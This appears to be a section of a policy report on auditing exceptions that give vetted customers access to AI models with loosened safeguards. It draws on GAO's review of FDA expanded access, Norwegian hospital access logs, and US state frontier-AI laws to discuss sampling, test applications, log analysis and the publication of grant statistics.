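An audit examines many past exceptions together, and the auditor should have approved none of them. This differs from monitoring, which covers one account at a time and may be done by members of the team that approved the account. An audit can reveal problems that no single flag would, such as a reviewer who approves nearly everything or a group of accounts that nobody remembers exempting.

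### Procedure, use and overall effect

A procedural audit checks whether each grant followed the developer's own rules. A usage audit checks whether approved users stayed within their grants. A system audit assesses whether the exceptions, taken together, do more good than harm. A developer can pass one audit and fail another. For example, it could document every grant correctly while users ignore the conditions, or everyone could follow the rules while most of the benefit goes to people who hardly needed the exceptions.

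| Audit | What the auditor compares | Access needed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Grant records with the written rules | Applications, records, account settings, the reviewers themselves | Internal auditors through the year; an outside auditor annually |
| Usage | What users did with what their grants permitted | Stored requests and answers, sign-in records, the customer's staff | Internal auditors, or outside auditors bound to confidentiality |
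| System | Benefits and harms of the programme with those of a stricter or looser one | Totals of applications and refusals, incident reports, users' results, reports from victims | A regulator or independent researchers |

Internal auditors know the systems and can start at once, but they work for the company whose decisions they check. They should report to the board, because the manager of the exceptions team has a reason to soften their findings. Outside auditors have more freedom to criticise but see only the files they are given. A regulator with legal powers could demand files from several developers and notice, for example, that one had approved an applicant a week after another refused the same applicant for forging a document.

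Data retention limits restrict what a usage audit can cover. If a developer keeps requests for 30 days, an annual auditor can read only about 8% of the year's activity. The auditor could instead pick some grants at random each month and have the developer keep the requests made under those grants until someone has read them. Customers would have to agree to this in their contracts. For a customer with zero data retention, the auditor can check little more than the settings, the sign-in records and whatever the customer is willing to show.

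System audits are the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the exceptions. A security team may report that it fixed 40 flaws with a less restricted model, but it might have fixed 30 of them with the ordinary one. A developer with more qualified applicants than it can admit at once could measure the benefits by admitting them in random order and comparing those already admitted with those still waiting. The harms are rarer and harder to detect, since an attacker will not report them and a victim may not know which model the attacker used.

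### The steps of a procedural audit

Suppose a developer believes it has 3,000 active grants.

1. **Obtain the full list of grants and refusals.** The auditor should take it directly from the application system and include withdrawn, expired and unfinished cases. Nobody can sample a file that is missing from the list.
2. **Compare the list with the technical settings.** Suppose 3,140 accounts have a safeguard switched off. The gap looks like 140, but when the auditor matches the accounts one by one, 2,900 have a valid grant, 240 have none, and 100 grants have never been switched on. The 240 need explaining first.
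3. **Draw a sample.** The auditor chooses the files, not the programme's manager, and includes refusals as well as approvals.
4. **Decide the cases again.** New reviewers see the evidence that the first reviewer had, but not the decision, the reasons or anything that happened later. If they knew that a customer had since misused its access, the approval would look careless even if it had been sensible at the time.
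5. **Interview people.** A file may state that the reviewer telephoned the applicant, but only the reviewer can explain what they do when nobody answers. Customers' administrators and refused applicants will know about other problems.
6. **Report the findings.** For each fault, the report should give the likely cause, the person who has to correct it and a deadline. It should go to someone who can overrule the exceptions team.
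7. **Check the corrections.** A few months later, the auditor draws a new sample. Looking at the old files again would show only that staff had repaired the ones they knew about.

Sensible reviewers sometimes disagree, so the fourth step needs a baseline rate of disagreement. Suppose the new reviewers would have refused 12 of 100 approved applications. If two new reviewers, working separately, disagree with each other on about 12 of the same 100, the original decisions were probably no worse than theirs, though the criteria may be too vague. If they disagree on only three, the developer should look closely at the 12 approvals.

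### How many files to read

Small samples often miss rare faults. Suppose 10 of the 3,000 grants are improper and the auditor reads 100 at random. Each improper grant has a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is about (29/30)^10, or 71%.

| Files read, out of 3,000 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 improper grants |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29% |
| 300 | 65% |
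| 776 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 100% |

A clean sample still sets an upper limit on the fault rate. If an auditor reads 300 grants and finds no faults, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a 1% rate would give only about a 5% chance of drawing 300 sound files in a row (0.99^300). Dividing three by the number of files approximates this limit. Among 3,000 grants, a 1% fault rate would still mean 30 improper ones, which is a lot if any of them involves a dangerous pathogen.

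These figures assume that the auditor recognises every improper grant by reading the file, but a forged client reference may look just like a real one. If the auditor notices only half of the improper grants, the chance of finding any among 100 files falls from 29% to about 15%, and finding none in 300 files shows only that the fault rate is below about 2%. Calling the clients in 50 files may therefore be more useful than reading another 200.

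The auditor should check every high-risk grant. Suppose that 50 of the 3,000 grants allow attacks on critical systems, and that one of the ten improper grants is among them. A random sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of including it. If the auditor instead reads all 50 high-risk files and 50 of the others, the work is about the same and the sample is certain to include it. The chance of finding at least one of the nine lower-risk improper grants drops from 26% to 14%. This is worthwhile if an improper malware-analysis grant does far less harm than an improper power-grid grant.

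### Applications written as tests

Auditors can test whether a detail about the applicant affects a reviewer's decision by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that detail, such as the firm's size, its country or how much it already spends with the developer. They cannot learn this from old files, which don't show how the reviewer would have treated a slightly different applicant.

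Suppose an auditor submits 60 pairs in which one applicant is a large company and the other a small one. In 50 pairs, both get the same answer. In the other ten, the large company alone is approved nine times and the small company alone once. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This would be good evidence of favouritism, even though reviewers treated both applicants alike in most pairs.

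Other test applications can contain a deliberate flaw, such as a client reference with a telephone number that nobody answers. If reviewers approve three out of 30 flawed applications, they miss about 10% of such flaws, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. A developer needs results like these for both its vetting and the safeguard it replaces to show that the vetting works as well.

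The two applications in a test pair should go to different reviewers or arrive weeks apart, or someone will recognise them. Real organisations can agree to lend their names, which avoids forging registrations and passports. Someone outside the exceptions team has to hold the list of tests and make sure no approved test exception is ever switched on. At half an hour each, 120 test applications take up 60 hours of reviewers' time, so honest applicants wait longer.

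### The Government Accountability Office's review of expanded access

GAO's 2017 review of compassionate use was mainly a system audit. GAO analysed four years of FDA's figures after checking them for obvious errors and comparing them with what FDA had already published. It also gathered information from nine drug companies and 14 other people and organisations, including groups representing patients and physicians.

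FDA did well on procedure. It met the 30-day limit for every non-emergency application whose timing it tracked. The median answer to an emergency application took less than a day, but the slowest took 15 days at the drug centre and 25 at the centre for biological products. An auditor who saw only the medians would miss these two files, which are probably the first ones worth reading.

FDA's data had equally important gaps. Besides companies' refusals, it left out how long FDA took to answer requests filed as amendments to an existing trial application, and how many patients were treated under group programmes. Those programmes may have treated more patients than single-patient requests did, even though single-patient requests made up almost 96% of the total. FDA allowed 5,452 single-patient requests and 245 group requests, so group programmes would have treated more people if they averaged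 just 23 patients each. One company told GAO that 400 patients had received its drug through a single programme.

An auditor should count the people who can use each AI exception as well as the number of exceptions granted, because one grant may cover a single analyst and another a team of 75.

GAO had no way to count the companies' refusals. It asked the nine companies about their experience, but it had not chosen them at random, and it warned that their answers did not represent the industry. GAO analysed totals and did not re-examine individual requests, so FDA's 99% approval rate does not show how often FDA was right to approve. The work also took 15 months, from March 2016 to June 2017. An AI developer may replace its models several times in that period, and an audit that slow would describe a programme that no longer existed.

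FDA revised its guidance in response to GAO's one recommendation, but some companies still worried about how FDA would use reports of harm. GAO learned of these concerns from later interviews and would have missed them if it had checked only that FDA had published the revised guidance.

### Patient records in Norway

Hospital record systems usually let staff open the records of patients in their own department. Because patients may also need care from other departments, many systems let a doctor or nurse open another patient's record by giving a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. So many staff used them so often that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the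 reasons in it came from a preset list or explained nothing.

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a thesis on access to patient records, gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral work on eight hospitals. In one month, the ordinary exception accounted for 17% of all record views, and a separate emergency route for 0.07%. The counts printed beside these percentages do not fit a common total, so the 17% is rough. But a project at Rikshospitalet, a large Oslo hospital, similarly found that about 15% of opened documents were reached by exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a Norwegian study, apparently Røstad and Edsberg's, in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves by exception and opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

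At Rikshospitalet, a third of the people who used the exception most did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 heavy users interviewed for the project, about half found the procedure irritating and the rest said you get used to it. Both reactions are bad for an auditor. If staff click the first reason on the list several times a day, a nurse who looks up a neighbour's records will click the same one, and her entry in the log will look the same as theirs.

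When exceptions become routine, the rule usually needs changing, as ACUS advises for frequent waivers. Røstad and Edsberg found that the few informative reasons in the log were a good starting point, because they showed which ordinary work the access rules did not allow for. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, concludes that access should follow the patient's course of treatment. An AI developer could sort the reasons in its grant records to look for similar gaps in its own rules.

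Rewriting a rule can also hide the problem. Hystad reports that Sørlandet Hospital gave staff wider access than it had first intended, partly because they found it cumbersome to use the exceptions so often. Exceptions presumably fell, but staff no longer had to justify some of the access they once did. If a developer's exceptions drop by half after it rewrites a rule, an auditor should therefore check whether the requests it stopped blocking were harmless.

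Hospital staff approved their own exceptions, which sets these apart from most AI exceptions. The closest AI parallel is the switch that an approved Daybreak user turns on before a request. If an analyst turns it on for 5% of requests, auditors can use the log to identify the work that needed looser safeguards, but they can't if she leaves it on all day.

### Finding misuse in very large logs

The University of Michigan's hospitals produced more than 4 million log entries in a single week, too many for anyone to read in full. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), hospitals commonly audited such logs only after a complaint, or checked only the records of famous patients, which does little for an ordinary patient who suspects nothing.

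In the paper, Fabbri and LeFevre proposed using software to explain as many of the entries as possible. If a patient had an appointment with a doctor on Tuesday, auditors don't need to investigate why the doctor opened the patient's record that day, and they can concentrate on the entries that remain unexplained. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) notes that such explanations could account for over 94% of accesses. At that rate, Michigan would still have had up to 240,000 unexplained entries a week.

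A pilot in Oslo scored each access by how unusual it was. Hospital staff and outside specialists drew up 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight of them on about 7.3 million look-ups. The software gave 150 look-ups a particularly high score, and 29 of those went to clinical managers for follow-up. That number is manageable, but the figures do not show how many snoopers received a low score.

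An AI developer can use both methods in a usage audit, treating the written scope of a grant as the explanation for the user's activity. A malware analyst's grant would explain malware analysis but not a request for an exploit. However, a dishonest user can misuse a grant while staying within the explanation. Someone with a grant for testing a client's network may test a different network in exactly the same way, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the activity that the software has explained.

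Denmark involves patients in detecting misuse of their health records because they are best able to recognise it. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* reports that patients there can read the log of who opened their records, and that they get a letter if a doctor with no apparent reason to treat them has done so. Auditors also check a random sample of the logs and find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence. An AI developer could similarly write to the owner of a system named in a testing grant and say when the tests took place. An owner who had never heard of the tester could then quickly alert the developer.

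Audits can also discourage proper use. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would record that they had read it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. A security analyst with an exception may similarly hesitate to examine a suspicious file. Developers can reduce this hesitation by telling users in advance what auditors look for, and by asking users about unusual requests before accusing them of misuse.

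### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models. All three require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
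| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duty to report individual exceptions | None | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only Illinois requires independent audits. The other two states require a developer to describe how it uses outside parties to assess risk, a much weaker duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York legislators cut the highest penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect.

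The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material deviation from the law and explain the auditor's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

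None of the three laws mentions individual exceptions. Each requires developers to publish "generally applicable restrictions" on the use of a model, and an individual exception is not generally applicable. The Illinois audit could still cover exceptions indirectly, because the auditor checks whether developers comply with their own frameworks, as the law requires. If a framework states that two trained reviewers approve every exemption from the biology classifiers, an auditor can ask for the exemptions and check each one for two signatures. If the framework mentions only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has almost nothing to check.

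This gives developers an incentive to be vague, since they can face a penalty for breaking a specific promise but not for failing to make one. The laws limit that incentive a little by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a promise about vetting.

Many exceptions would fall outside the audit even with a specific framework, because the laws deal only with catastrophic risks. Illinois's law and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition includes helping someone make a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs an approved model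 by hand would therefore generally not come under the cyberattack part, however much damage he did. Both laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity, which covers much of what a government customer would do under a contractual exception.

State laws partly cover exemptions for a developer's own staff. All three states require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that switches off its biology classifiers for thousands of contractors would have good reason to include that in its assessment. All three laws also forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. In Illinois, employees who work on serious safety incidents can also report violations anonymously within the company and get monthly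 updates on the inquiry. An auditor should ask to see those reports, because an employee is more likely to reveal that a manager has been approving friends' requests than an auditor is to discover it from a sample of 100 files.

### Publishing grants and refusals

The tiers and criteria that Anthropic and OpenAI publish set out what applicants have to show, but not what share of them succeed. Anthropic's total of banned accounts doesn't show this either, because it covers the whole service. The FDA's annual table of requests received and allowed is a better model, despite its gaps.

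A paper published by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, argues that access to models with advanced cyber abilities should not depend on the private judgement of each developer. Its four authors, who work at the American telecommunications company Comcast, compare the problem with the early days of security research, when people who found software flaws had no agreed way of reporting them. Shared rules eventually gave companies time to fix a flaw before its publication and gave researchers some legal protection. The paper calls for a similar public framework that answers five questions:

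- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who sets the rules of use and the consequences of breaking them?

The paper asks for open criteria and an open application process, because refused organisations otherwise have to guess whether they failed because of "risk, relevance, or relationships". It does not ask for counts of grants and refusals. Open criteria would tell a small network operator whether it should qualify, but only the counts would show whether operators like it actually get in. Comcast runs networks that such a framework would probably favour. That is relevant to the argument that infrastructure companies deserve early access, but it does not weaken the case for publishing the rules.

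Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. The table suggests where to divide it.

| Publish | Show only to the auditor | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals in each tier | Names of approved customers | Attackers would know which accounts to steal |
| Number of people covered, by region and size of organisation | Any group with fewer than ten grants | Readers could work out who holds them |
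| Broad reasons for refusal | The details that exposed a false application | Dishonest applicants would correct them |
| Confirmed cases of misuse, and how long each lasted | Investigations still under way | The suspect could destroy evidence |

A developer that leaves out small numbers also has to make sure readers can't work them out from the other figures. Suppose it reports 40 grants in one country, 25 to banks and 14 to hospitals, and hides the figure for power companies. Anyone can subtract to find that one power company has an exception, and in a small country they can guess which one. To prevent this, the developer has to merge hospitals and power companies into one category or hide a second figure. It can also publish each quarter's figures three months late, so that attackers can't use a sudden rise to infer that new accounts have just gone live.

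Applicants can't learn what a good application looks like from numbers alone, so a developer could also publish a few typical approvals and refusals with the identifying details changed. ACUS suggests much the same for agencies.

Under the state laws, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible, and a developer could voluntarily apply it to its exception statistics. Readers would then know that a figure was missing, and an auditor could later check whether it was really withheld for security.
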